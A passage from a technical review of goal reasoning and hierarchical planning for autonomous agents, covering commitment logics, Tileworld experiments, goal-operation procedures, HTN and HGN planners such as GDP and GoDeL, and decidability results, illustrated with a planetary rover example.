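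The estimates don't settle which goal should give way. Harland and colleagues mention two policies: an agent could favour the goals closest to completion, or favour the others so that each goal gets a fair share of the agent's time. Their method also considers each goal separately, ignores how goals affect each other, and doesn't cover suspended goals. If the rover has suspended $d_C$ after taking two of six frames, an estimate from before the pause could therefore be too high, because the frames may be useless by the time the rover returns.

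## When should an agent change its goal instead of its plan?

An estimate of progress can help an agent choose which goal to set aside, but not decide whether to set one aside. If the rover's wheels slip on the way to site A, it needs another route, but a new route won't help if the scientists have lost interest in the site. Logicians have treated this as a question about commitment, specifically about what would release an agent from a goal.

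### Persistent goals and the reasons behind them

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analysed an intention as a chosen goal together with a commitment to it, and they defined the commitment by the conditions under which the agent can drop the goal. An agent has a persistent goal $\varphi$ if it wants $\varphi$ to become true, believes that $\varphi$ is false now, and will keep wanting it until it believes either that $\varphi$ has come true or that $\varphi$ never will. In a weaker version, the goal also depends on a reason $q$, and the agent can give up the goal once it believes that $q$ is false. The agent then has to keep the goal until

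$$\text{BEL}(\varphi)\ \vee\ \text{BEL}(\Box\neg\varphi)\ \vee\ \text{BEL}(\neg q)$$

where $\text{BEL}$ means "the agent believes that".

On this account, an agent should replan after a failure if $\varphi$ is still possible and $q$ still holds. It has grounds to change the goal only if $\varphi$ has become impossible, as with the rover's goal of taking three sharp images before sunset, or if the reason $q$ no longer holds, as when the battle moves away from the town centre.

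Both tests are hard to apply. A planner that stops at a time limit without finding a plan hasn't shown that no plan exists, so an agent that treats a timeout as proof will give up some goals too early. The second test depends on which $q$ the designer writes down. If $q$ is "the commander hasn't withdrawn the order", an agent out of radio contact will carry on towards an empty town centre. If $q$ is "the fighting is in the town centre", the agent can check for itself, but if the commander wanted the town centre for its radio mast, the agent will wrongly abandon the goal when the fighting moves. The definition also covers only giving up a goal, so it doesn't determine whether the rover should try for medium resolution next.

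### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intentions as a basic attitude alongside beliefs and goals, which let them write different degrees of commitment as separate axioms. In their logic time branches, because the agent can choose between actions. Let $A\Diamond\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ eventually holds on every branch, and $E\Diamond\varphi$ that it eventually holds on at least one. All three axioms have the form

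$$\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond\varphi)\ \rightarrow\ A\big(\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond\varphi)\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{release}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until" and also allows the intention to last forever if the release condition never holds. Only the release condition differs:

| Commitment | Release condition | If a landslide buries site C | If the scientists cancel site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | $\text{BEL}(\varphi)$ | Keeps trying | Keeps trying |
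| Single-minded | $\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\text{BEL}(E\Diamond\varphi)$ | Can give up | Keeps trying |
| Open-minded | $\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\text{GOAL}(E\Diamond\varphi)$ | Can give up | Can give up if it no longer has the goal |

An open-minded agent can give up an impossible goal because another axiom requires agents to believe that their goals are achievable. Once the rover stops believing that it can reach site C, it can no longer have that as a goal.

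Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that an agent eventually gives up every intention, to prevent endless procrastination. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so the two axioms together imply that it will eventually believe this. If its beliefs are also always true, it will actually succeed. The proof never uses the agent's actions. The axioms simply exclude any case where the world prevents what a blindly committed agent with true beliefs intends. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their first theorems hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about the goal while doing so. They expect agents to keep these beliefs in a world free of surprises, where an agent has the least need to change its goals.

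They also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. It can change its goals, but it stays committed to a means as long as it believes the means is still an option.

Open-minded commitment is the most useful of the three strategies for an agent that takes orders, but also the easiest to abuse, because its axiom places no limit on how the agent's goals change. A rover that drops site C as a goal for no reason satisfies the axiom, as does one that receives a cancellation. Rao and Georgeff match this strategy to Cohen and Levesque's goals with reasons, but the match is only approximate, because a goal with a reason comes with a condition that somebody else can inspect.

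### How often to check

An agent that checked its release conditions after every action would spend much of its time thinking. To study the trade-off between thinking and acting, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built the Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent fills holes with tiles while obstacles, tiles and holes appear and disappear. In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), they hypothesised that the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning depends largely on its environment.

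In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish the current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and measured the share of available points each agent collected. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time on deliberation that rarely altered their choice. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, since a bold agent may keep heading for a hole that has disappeared.

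Pollack repeated the work in a richer Tileworld in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Her agent also had to keep itself fueled, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of environmental change, running 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The degrees of commitment ranged from seldom reconsidering before finishing a plan to stopping to weigh every perceived change.

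The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world changed faster, peaked and then shrank, and both agents did very badly in the fastest world. Pollack explains the peak by two effects of faster change. Deliberating does more harm because there is less time for it, but ignoring a new option also does more harm because the agent completes fewer tasks and each one matters more.

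Pollack presents this as a replication, and it confirms that commitment can help. But her committed agent never fell behind, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents lost their lead in fast-changing worlds. The difference may come from how she implemented commitment. Her agent filters out options that conflict with its current plan unless they are important enough to trigger an override, so it can still respond to those, unlike an agent that reconsiders nothing until its plan is complete.

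A release condition works only as well as the schedule for checking it. A single-minded rover that checks once a day is blindly committed for the rest of the day. The Tileworld is less useful for deciding which goal to switch to, because its holes have known scores that the agent can compare, while the rover has no such scores for its images.

### Keeping goals in order of priority

An order of priority is a cheaper substitute for scores. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, give an account in which an agent keeps all its goals in a ranked list and works out from the list which ones to pursue. Let $F_0$ be the set of futures that the agent's knowledge leaves open, and let $G_i$ be the set of futures that satisfy the goal ranked $i$. The agent goes down the list:

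$$F_i = \begin{cases} F_{i-1} \cap G_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ F_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A goal that would leave no possible future becomes inactive, but the agent doesn't delete it. When the world changes, the agent works through its list of goals again, and an inactive goal may become active.

Suppose the rover's list starts with keeping its charge above the reserve, followed by $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$. When the battery runs low, the rover can no longer satisfy all four, so $d_C$ becomes inactive. If the sky clears an hour later and the solar panels recover, the rover recomputes the list and takes up $d_C$ again. A single-minded rover could have dropped $d_C$ for good when it became impossible.

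The list can also handle weaker goals if someone writes them down in advance. If the designer places "an image of C at medium resolution or better" just below $d_C$, the rover falls back to it whenever $d_C$ is inactive. Erosion then means choosing among goals that a person has already ranked, so the rover can't make up its own compromise.

But a strict ranking can't express the combined value of several goals. If photographing A takes 60% of the battery's capacity, B and C take 30% each, and the rover has 60% available, it will photograph only A, even though the scientists might well prefer images of both B and C.

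### Choosing between goal operations

When something unexpected happens, an agent can often select another goal from its agenda, weaken its current goal or formulate a new one to deal with the problem. MIDCA's developers had no general method for choosing among these responses. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni et al., 2021) proposed a method for choosing between selecting and formulating a goal.

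Their agent controls a simulated underwater vehicle that searches part of Gray's Reef, a marine sanctuary off Georgia, for places where tagged fish gather. It has 25 survey goals, one for each cell of a grid, and 600 time units. Remoras, which are fish that attach themselves to the hull, halve its speed each time one arrives. Currents push it off course, and blockades close the way between some cells. When the agent's observations don't match its expectations, it does the following:

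1. It formulates a candidate goal $g_f$ that responds to the problem, such as gliding backwards to shake off the remora.
2. It selects another candidate $g_s$ from its agenda, such as surveying a different cell.
3. It estimates which goals on the agenda the problem affects.
4. If $g_s$ is among them, it pursues $g_f$. Otherwise it pursues $g_s$.

The agent removes a remora because it slows the vehicle wherever the vehicle goes. When a blockade closes one route, the agent surveys a cell it can still reach.

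Kondrakunta and colleagues first showed that responding to problems is worthwhile. Over 300 trials with remoras, they measured how well three search methods identified the cells where fish gathered, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Agents that only selected goals scored between 0.22 and 0.29. When they could also formulate goals, the same methods scored between 0.51 and 0.70. The researchers then compared their procedure with agents that always preferred selection or always preferred formulation, in 100 trials with one gathering place each. Since there was only one place to find, recall gives the number of trials in which the agent found it:

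| Problems in the simulation | Always select | Always formulate | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras and currents | 62 (F1 0.760) | 67 (F1 0.766) | 84 (F1 0.908) |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | 54 (F1 0.697) | 65 (F1 0.765) | 79 (F1 0.872) |

This is a substantial gain from a very simple test, though in one simulated environment. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that near the end of a mission, surveying one more cell slowly can be better than spending the remaining time removing a remora. But a remora affects every survey goal, so the procedure favours removal however little time is left, as long as the agent has the resources. The procedure also reorders goals and adds new ones but never alters a survey goal, so the agent can run out of time but can't end up with an easier version of its task.

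Their later procedure adds goal change, which makes the choice harder. In *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (2022), Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox have the agent consider three factors. It rates the effects of the problem as high or low, based on the harm to its goals, the harm to its own condition and how often the problem recurs. It ranks goals by type, with crises first, then self-preservation, then achievement. It also estimates whether it has the resources for more than 85% of its goals. It then applies rules in order:

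1. If any effect is high and resources are sufficient, formulate a new goal.
2. If all effects are low, resources are sufficient, and selection and change lead to goals of different types, choose the operation that leads to the higher type.
3. If the types are the same, choose the operation that uses fewer resources.

They add an optional rule that if resources are insufficient, the agent should delegate.

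The main weakness concerns goal change. An agent usually weakens a goal because it is short of resources, as with the tower and the mortar, but the rules that choose between selection and change require sufficient resources. Under the optional rule, a rover short of power would hand over its goals, and if it had no partner, none of these rules would apply. The third rule, by contrast, can favour weakening a goal when the agent doesn't need to. If the rover has enough power to photograph B sharply or A coarsely, it takes the coarse image because that uses less power. Over a long mission, a preference for the option that uses less power could steadily weaken goals even though each choice follows the rules.

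A definition of goal change could have prevented this. The earlier workshop version, *Agent Goal Management using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2021), defined goal change as replacing a goal with one that has the same objective, though the approach may differ. By 2022 the definition required only a similar goal that differs as little as possible. Neither version of the procedure checks either condition.

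The 2022 experiments compared the procedure with an agent that ignores problems, one that chooses operations at random, and an ideal agent in a world without problems. They ran 300 trials in the marine simulation and 2,000 per agent in a construction domain, where agents build towers while an arsonist burns them and a thief steals blocks. In both domains, the agent that used the procedure gradually caught up with the ideal agent, the random agent came third, and the agent that ignored problems came last. Kondrakunta and colleagues report only curves of the percentage of goals achieved over time. They don't say whether a weakened goal counts as achieved, so the curves don't show whether the agent kept to its original goals or finished easier ones. They also left out the always-select and always-formulate agents, which were stronger competitors than the random agent.

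### Planning for a reward

Paredes and Ruml argue that goal reasoning doesn't need a separate component, because a planner that pursues a reward will switch goals when switching earns more reward. They were responding to an experiment by Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2013), in which an agent with a goal reasoner beat both an agent that planned once and an agent that replanned for its original goal. The scenarios came from a strategy game in which the agent gathers resources, escorts a harvester and explores.

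Paredes and Ruml rebuilt these scenarios in a simpler grid called Harvester World. Delivering food to the base earns 50 points. Each harvester move loses 1 point, moving a defender loses 1 point per cell, and sharing a cell with an enemy loses 10. Their planner uses hindsight optimization. At each step, it generates several complete versions of the world that fit the known facts, finds a good plan in each, and takes the action with the best average result. It then observes what happened and repeats the process.

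- In resource gathering, the harvester sets out for food 7 cells away and finds some at 4 cells. It turns back with the nearer food. A round trip earns $50 - 14 = 36$ points for the first source and $50 - 8 = 42$ for the second, so the switch needs no rule about changing goals.
- In the escort scenario, the planner sends the defender along before it has seen an enemy, because enemies appear in some of the imagined worlds.
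- In exploration, the harvester meets obstacles that block all paths to one source of food. No plan can now earn anything there, so it goes to the other.

These runs show that a planner can produce the behaviour, but not that it does so as well as a goal reasoner. Paredes and Ruml ran one instance of the first scenario, ten of the second and one of the third. They report no scores and didn't run a goal reasoner in the same world. They claim only that the problems don't require a distinct goal-reasoning module, and the evidence supports that claim.

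The planner works because it has an explicit higher objective, the points, and a model of possible surprises, which covers how enemies move and the new food that appears whenever the harvester collects some. Before the rover could plan this way, someone would have to supply its utilities, including numbers for lateness and the risk of a flat battery, even if the problem were called multilevel planning.

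Paredes and Ruml accept that a single planner couldn't handle a battalion commander's problems, and they sketch three ways to connect several planners. A high-level planner can pass its actions down as goals, restrict the states a lower planner may consider, or estimate how promising each state is without ruling any out. A lower planner that receives only restrictions or estimates has no separate goal for each step, so an operator has less to inspect.

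Kondrakunta and colleagues' rules also depend on human judgments about what matters, both in the ranking of goal types and in the thresholds that experts set for "high". The choice between the two approaches therefore depends partly on how a designer can best state an objective. Numbers allow finer trade-offs, but a wrong number affects every decision that uses it, and a bad rule may be easier to notice than a bad weight.

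### A classical planner with changing goals

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues look for a position between the two, adding as little as possible to classical planning. To the usual transition system $\Sigma$ they add a set of goals $G$, a set of goal refinements $R$ and a function $\beta$, which gives a goal-transition system $\Theta = (\Sigma, G, R, \beta)$. Each refinement $r$ has preconditions, a list of conditions to add to the goal and a list to delete, just as a planning action does for the state:

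$$\beta(g, r, s) = \begin{cases} (g \setminus \text{DEL}(r)) \cup \text{ADD}(r) & \text{if } \text{PRE}(r) \subseteq g \cup s \\ g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Cardona-Rivera and colleagues sketch a language for goal refinements, called GRUPS, as an extension of PDDL. In their adventure game, a "fetch quest" refinement applies when the player and another character are in the same place, and it adds the goal that the character has the requested object. For the rover, a designer could write a refinement that replaces "high" with "medium" when the goal is $\text{delivered}(A, \text{high})$ and the battery is low. Before the mission, a person could then read a file of these refinements and see every goal change the agent can make.

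They haven't yet supplied an algorithm or an experiment, and they say the field can't yet tell in general when an agent needs a new goal and when it needs a repaired plan. They still use a broken invariant as the trigger for considering a goal change. For the rover, an invariant about the charge it expects to have at sunset would give an earlier warning than the reserve itself.

An invariant can also serve as Cohen and Levesque's reason $q$. If the designer lists "the fighting is in the town centre" as an invariant of the commander's order, the agent will notice when the battle moves and check whether its goal should change. It can then adopt a new goal only if someone has written a refinement that leads to one.

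## How do planners break a goal into smaller goals?

A large goal, such as delivering images from three sites, is easier to plan for in parts. In the goal lifecycle, breaking a goal into parts is one way to generate an expansion. A planner can split either the activity the agent must perform or the condition it must bring about. This choice determines whether the planner can check that the parts together achieve the original goal.

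### Tasks and their names

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning breaks tasks into subtasks. The planner keeps a list of tasks, which are either primitive, meaning that the agent can perform them as single actions, or compound. For each compound task, an engineer supplies methods, each with preconditions and a list of subtasks. The planner takes the first task on the list. If the task is primitive, the planner adds the action to the plan and works out the resulting state. If it is compound, the planner replaces it with the subtasks of a method whose preconditions hold, and backtracks to try another method if that one doesn't produce a plan. The plan is complete when the list is empty. SHOP, the planner inside MIDCA, works this way, as does its successor SHOP2. Engineers have used such planners for military planning, computer games and the control of drones.

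In the standard version, a compound task is only a name, defined entirely by the methods attached to it. Suppose the rover has a task called "image site A", and the engineer's method for it is to drive there and take the picture, with no step for sending it. The planner works through both steps and returns the plan when its list is empty, even though the scientists won't receive the picture. The planner has no other description of the task to check the plan against.

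*Hierarchical Goal Network Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and Nau, 2011) traced repeated problems in applications to this lack of correspondence between tasks and classical goals. *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues, 2012) describes the common mistake of translating the goal $g_1 \wedge g_2$ into two tasks, first to achieve $g_1$ and then to achieve $g_2$, even though the plan for the second task may undo $g_1$. At the 2000 International Planning Competition, the organisers disqualified SHOP because an incorrect translation made it return a wrong answer. One HTN formalism has a special task, $\text{achieve}(p)$, after which $p$ must be true. But the planner can reach $p$ only through methods labelled for that task, and checking that $p$ is true can cause a lot of backtracking.

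### Methods made of goals

In hierarchical goal network (HGN) planning, the planner splits conditions instead. States, actions and goal formulas are the same as in classical planning. A method $m$ has a name, preconditions $\text{pre}(m)$ and a sequence of subgoals $\text{sub}(m) = \langle g_1, \dots, g_k \rangle$, each of which is a goal formula. Its postcondition $\text{post}(m)$ is the last subgoal, $g_k$, or $\text{pre}(m)$ if the method has no subgoals.

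A method is relevant to a goal $g$ if its postcondition makes at least one condition in $g$ true and none false. The same test applies to an action's effects. The planner can work out which goals a method serves from its postcondition, so an engineer doesn't have to label the method with them.

The solutions to a problem with initial state $s_0$ and goal $g$ are the plans that come from these three cases:

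1. If $g$ already holds in $s_0$, the empty plan is a solution.
2. If an action is relevant to $g$ and the agent can perform it in $s_0$, then that action followed by any solution for $g$ from the new state is a solution.
3. If a method is relevant to $g$ and its preconditions hold in $s_0$, then plans for $g_1, \dots, g_k$ in order, followed by any solution for $g$ from the state they lead to, form a solution.

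In the third case the planner comes back to $g$ and tests it after dealing with all the subgoals, so a method's subgoals only have to help with part of $g$. Requirements engineers, by contrast, look for subgoals that together logically entail the parent goal.

It follows that every solution to an HGN problem also solves the classical problem with the same actions, initial state and goal, so splitting a goal in this way can't weaken it. A task method can replace a goal with a weaker one, as the SHOP method does when it stacks blocks without mortar because the mortar has run out. In an HGN, a method that ends in $\text{on}(A,B)$ isn't relevant to $\text{stable-on}(A,B)$, so the planner would report failure. The agent would then have to change its goal openly or ask someone.

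The 2012 definitions put all subgoals in a fixed order. A later version uses a goal network $gn = (T, \prec)$, where $T$ is a set of nodes that each contain a goal and $\prec$ is a partial order over them. The rover's three deliveries can be three nodes with no order between them, so the planner can choose which site to visit first.

### GDP plans the rover's day

Shivashankar and colleagues' planner is called GDP, for Goal Decomposition Planner. It keeps a stack of goals, which at first contains only the overall goal, and repeats these steps:

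1. If the stack is empty, return the plan.
2. If the goal on top of the stack already holds, remove it and start again.
3. Otherwise, collect every action and method that is relevant to that goal and applicable in the current state. If there are none, report failure.
4. Choose one. If it is an action, add it to the plan and update the state. If it is a method, put its subgoals on top of the stack.

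Suppose the rover starts at its base with the mast down. It can drive between any two places, but only with the mast down, and it can raise and lower the mast. It can photograph a site if it is there with the mast up, and it can transmit any image that it has captured and not yet sent. The engineer writes one method:

- Name: $\text{image-site}(x)$
- Preconditions: the camera works, and the rover has not captured $x$ at high resolution.
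- Subgoals: $\langle \text{at}(x),\ \text{mast-up},\ \text{captured}(x, \text{high}),\ \text{delivered}(x, \text{high}) \rangle$

The last subgoal for site A is $d_A$, so the method is relevant to the overall goal $d_A \wedge d_B \wedge d_C$. GDP could start with any of the three sites. If it picks A, it continues as follows:

| Goal on top of the stack | GDP's choice |
|---|---|
| $d_A \wedge d_B \wedge d_C$ | The method $\text{image-site}(A)$ |
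| $\text{at}(A)$ | Drive to A |
| $\text{mast-up}$ | Raise the mast |
| $\text{captured}(A, \text{high})$ | Photograph A |
| $d_A$ | Transmit the image of A |
| $d_A \wedge d_B \wedge d_C$ | The method $\text{image-site}(B)$ |
| $\text{at}(B)$ | None, so GDP reports failure |

The rover can't drive to B with its mast up. It could lower the mast, but that action isn't relevant, because its effect is not part of the goal $\text{at}(B)$. Every other order of sites fails in the same way. The engineer has to add a second method, $\text{travel}(y)$. It applies when the mast is up, and its subgoals are $\langle \text{mast-down}, \text{at}(y) \rangle$. GDP then finds a plan with 14 actions, four for the first site and five for each of the others.

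Shivashankar and colleagues prove that GDP is complete, meaning that it can find every solution the three cases allow, but those cases depend on the methods. They also prove that for any classical problem, some set of methods allows every solution. The proof uses a method for every loop-free path through the states, and nobody could write that many for a problem of realistic size. When GDP fails, the cause may only be a missing method, so an agent shouldn't conclude that its goal is impossible.

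### What the planner can check

Suppose the scientists also want the mast down at the end of the day, so the goal is $\text{mast-down} \wedge d_A \wedge d_B \wedge d_C$. An engineer using tasks might write "stow the mast" followed by three imaging tasks. The mast starts down, the imaging tasks raise it, and the plan ends with it up. GDP checks the full goal again after the last image and lowers the mast because mast-down is false.

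The same test can save work. If a second rover has already delivered the image of site B, GDP can stop once the first has delivered A and C and lowered its mast, because the whole goal then holds. In an HTN, by contrast, a recursive task needs an extra method for the case where nothing remains to do. GDP may still choose the method for B, though, because a method counts as relevant even if the condition it achieves already holds. The engineer can prevent this by adding a precondition to that method that nobody has delivered the image yet.

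It's also easier to check a finished plan against a goal than against a task. A program can check the goal by simulating the actions and looking at the last state. To check that the plan is a legitimate way of performing a task, it has to find methods that lead to the plan. Ruml notes in a lecture on hierarchical planning that this is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The check is much easier if the planner supplies its breakdown of the task along with the plan.

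These checks compare a predicted state with a formula. They don't detect a sharp image of the wrong rock or cover conditions that must hold throughout the day. A subgoal only has to be true when the planner removes it from the stack, so the rover's battery reserve has to go into the preconditions of its actions.

Some tasks also have no end state to test. If an engineer wants the rover to drive slowly past an instrument so that a team can calibrate it, the state may look the same afterwards. An HGN can handle this with an artificial condition, $\text{fin}_t$, that becomes true when task $t$ is finished. Shivashankar and colleagues use such conditions to translate any HTN problem with totally ordered subtasks into an HGN problem that is solvable exactly when the original is. They also translate in the other direction, so the two formalisms have the same expressive power in this sense. But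 $\text{fin}_t$ records only that the planner has worked through a method for $t$, which the task list already recorded.

### GDP against SHOP2 and FF

Shivashankar and colleagues compared GDP with SHOP2 and with FF, a classical planner that uses no methods. They gave SHOP2 and GDP essentially the same knowledge and allowed two hours per problem. They also tested GDP-h, a version of GDP that ranks its options by estimated distance to the goal. They could easily adapt FF's heuristic to make this estimate because GDP's subgoals are ordinary conditions.

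In the logistics domain, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, all the hierarchical planners took about the same time. FF was almost 100 times slower than SHOP2 with 60 packages, but found the shortest plans. FF solved no blocks world problems with more than 20 blocks, and no problems with more than 24 crates in Depots, which combines stacking with transport. The hierarchical planners solved much larger problems in both domains. In the Towers of Hanoi, they found optimal plans but ran out of memory or time on the larger puzzles.

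The fifth domain was a road network in three cities, for which the methods gave almost no guidance. GDP and SHOP2 solved only the smallest problems, with 10 locations per city. FF solved problems with up to 60 locations, and GDP-h solved problems of every size, up to 100 locations, with near-optimal plans. A heuristic can thus replace some of the knowledge that an engineer would otherwise write down.

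The researchers had no practical way to measure how hard the methods were to write, so they counted the symbols in each set of domain definitions:

| Domain | GDP | SHOP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 239 | 342 |
| Blocks world | 171 | 268 |
| Depots | 360 | 1,279 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 311 | 162 |
| Three-city routing | 39 | 87 |
| Total | 1,120 | 2,138 |

The researchers conclude that GDP's definitions need only about half as many symbols as SHOP2's. But Depots accounts for 919 of the 1,018 symbols saved, and without it GDP's total is only about 12% smaller. The Depots definitions for SHOP2 came with that planner, whereas the researchers wrote GDP's themselves, so a careful rewrite of the SHOP2 version might have narrowed the gap. For the Towers of Hanoi, GDP's definitions are longer because they need two artificial actions to control when a ring may move.

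Shuffling the order of the methods stopped SHOP2 from solving any problems but didn't affect GDP. This is mostly because the researchers wrote GDP's methods in a way that left at most one applicable at a time. They expect shuffling would also hurt GDP's performance if several were applicable.

### When a method is missing

GDP failed at site B because it lacked one method. *The GoDeL Planning System* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) removes this dependence on methods by changing what counts as a solution. Any plan that achieves every goal in the network in a permitted order is a solution, even if no method leads to it. GoDeL uses methods only to choose where to search first.

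GoDeL, short for Goal Decomposition with Landmarks, picks a goal with nothing before it in the network and tries three things in turn:

1. It tries the relevant actions and methods, as GDP does.
2. If none of them leads to a plan, it infers subgoals of its own. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for the goal. GoDeL computes landmarks and keeps those that are not already true, are not part of the goal, and have a relevant method.
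3. If that fails too, it tries any applicable action, relevant or not.

Suppose a planner has methods for moving packages within a city and between airports, but none for moving them between cities. Every plan for moving a package to another city takes it through two airports, so the package's arrival at each airport is a landmark. GoDeL adds these landmarks as subgoals, which its existing methods can then achieve.

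Without the $\text{travel}$ method, if the rover is at site A with its mast up, GoDeL finds a way to B on the third step. "Mast down" is a landmark for reaching B, but GoDeL discards it because no method achieves it. GoDeL then tries the applicable actions, one of which lowers the mast, making the drive to B both relevant and possible.

Shivashankar and colleagues prove that GoDeL returns only correct plans and can find a plan whenever one exists, however few methods it has. The second result holds only if the landmark generator never reports a false landmark. GoDeL must also remember which methods it has used in each state, or recursive methods could keep it running forever. If a complete search by GoDeL found no plan, that would therefore show that the goal is impossible according to the agent's model, which a failure by GDP does not show.

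In practice a search may not finish. Shivashankar and colleagues tested GoDeL in three domains with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, first with a complete set of methods, then with some removed, and finally with a single method. They measured how much of each plan came from the last resort of trying any applicable action:

| Domain | All methods | Some removed | One method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0% | 0% | 66% |
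| Blocks world | 9% | 48% | 59% |
| Depots | 8% | 59% | 75% |

In logistics, removing the method for deliveries between cities barely affected GoDeL's performance, because it inferred the missing subgoals. With only one method left, GoDeL took nearly ten times as long and its plans were almost twice as long. In Depots, GoDeL with all its methods solved every problem, up to 80 crates. GDP-h, with the same methods, solved problems with up to 64 crates, GoDeL with one method up to 32, and LAMA, a classical planner that also uses landmarks, up to 16.

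### Goals and tasks in one network

Some work is easier to describe as a condition to achieve (a goal) and some as a procedure to carry out (a task). *Hierarchical Planning* (Alford, Shivashankar et al., 2016) combines the two in goal-task networks. A goal-task network is a triple $(I, \prec, \alpha)$, where $I$ is a set of placeholders, $\prec$ is a partial order on them, and $\alpha$ assigns each placeholder either a goal or a task name. The rover's network could contain the goal $d_A$ followed by the calibration drive as a task.

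The planner may perform an action, remove a goal that already holds, or apply a method to a task or a goal. When it applies a method to a task, the subtasks replace the task. When it applies a method to a goal, it keeps the goal and places the new parts in front of it, so it must still satisfy the goal after finishing the parts.

*Hierarchical Planning* adds two optional permissions. Task insertion lets the planner put any applicable action into the plan, even if no method includes it, as GoDeL does in its third step. Task sharing lets one task count towards two parents. Suppose the rover's photograph and its spectrometer reading both begin with a task to warm up the electronics. A standard HTN planner has to warm them up twice, but with sharing it can merge the two tasks. Goals don't need this permission, since the planner removes the second "electronics warm" goal if the electronics are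 still warm. Sharing is optional for each pair of tasks, which is useful because a plan may repeat a task on purpose, for instance to take two readings and compare them.

Alford and colleagues also show how to translate any goal-task problem into an ordinary HTN problem with exactly the same plans. They don't recommend planning this way, because the translation hides what the goals mean and makes it harder to check a domain for errors or to use some heuristics.

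### Can a planner tell that no plan exists?

Under Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment, an agent may give up a goal that it believes to be impossible. Whether a planner can establish impossibility depends on what its methods may contain. A problem is semi-decidable if a program can always confirm that a plan exists, given enough time, but no program can always confirm that none does. These results from *Hierarchical Planning* and the earlier work it builds on hold for networks over a finite set of simple facts, and they describe the worst case:

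| Kind of network | Is there a plan? |
|---|---|
| Tasks, goals or both, partially ordered | Semi-decidable |
| The same, with task sharing | Semi-decidable |
| Goals only, totally ordered | EXPTIME-complete |
| Tasks and goals, with insertion | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Tasks and goals, with insertion and sharing | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |
| Goals only, with insertion | PSPACE-complete |

The problems in the last four rows of the table are all decidable. PSPACE, which includes classical planning, covers problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. EXPTIME covers problems that a program can solve in exponential time, and NEXPTIME covers those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time. For totally ordered goals, the theorem in the 2012 paper states only that the problem is decidable, but the 2016 paper credits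 the 2012 paper with the stronger EXPTIME result.

Partial order causes much of the difficulty in hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. Two unordered recursive tasks can generate sequences of steps that must match, and no general procedure can determine whether a match exists. HTN planning is decidable if the tasks are totally ordered or if no method leads back to its own task. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) showed that it is also decidable, without restricting the methods, if the planner can insert tasks that no method generated. Insertion makes the question easier because the planner no longer has to generate every action through a method. If the network contains only goals, the planner only has to guess an order for them and solve a classical problem for each in turn.

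This gives engineers a reason to write conditions where possible and to allow insertion. But insertion also reduces the engineer's control over the plan. If the engineer left an action out of every method because it is dangerous in some situations, a planner with insertion may still use it unless its preconditions rule it out.

### Goals that change while the agent works

Goal decomposition doesn't determine which goals an agent should have. In the preface to the 2013 workshop volume, Aha and his co-editors distinguish goal reasoning from frameworks in which agents are told their goals, and perhaps how to split them, but can't decide which ones to pursue. In the same volume, Shivashankar and colleagues propose hierarchical goal networks (HGNs) as a foundation for goal-driven autonomy, which needs planners that can work with "active" goals that may change during planning.

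An HGN suits replanning because a goal makes sense in whatever state the agent is in. If the wind turns the rover around on its way to B, the goal $\text{at}(B)$ still describes what it needs, and GDP can plan again from the new state. A half-finished task list is less useful because some of the completed steps may have been undone.

An agent that keeps the subgoals GDP infers can do unnecessary work, because GDP tests only the goal on top of its stack. If another rover delivers $d_A$ while the first is on its way to photograph A, then $\text{at}(A)$, $\text{mast-up}$ and $\text{captured}(A, \text{high})$ are still above $d_A$ on the stack, and GDP would achieve all three before testing $d_A$. The agent can avoid this by discarding the inferred subgoals and planning again from the goals it was given, which are also the ones a person would want to inspect.

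GTPyhop, a small Python planner that Nau and colleagues released in 2021, extends Pyhop, an earlier HTN planner in Python. Its to-do list can contain goals as well as actions and tasks, and it has methods for both goals and tasks. After a method for a goal finishes, GTPyhop by default checks that the goal holds and stops with an error if it doesn't. It has no corresponding check for tasks.

### Language models as a source of methods

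GoDeL fills gaps in an engineer's knowledge by searching. A language model can also fill them, since it is trained on descriptions of many everyday procedures, but its plans aren't guaranteed to work. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) combines a language model with an HTN planner based on Pyhop. When the planner can't find a plan for a compound task with its own methods, it prompts ChatGPT to break the task into primitive ones, then resumes ordinary planning.

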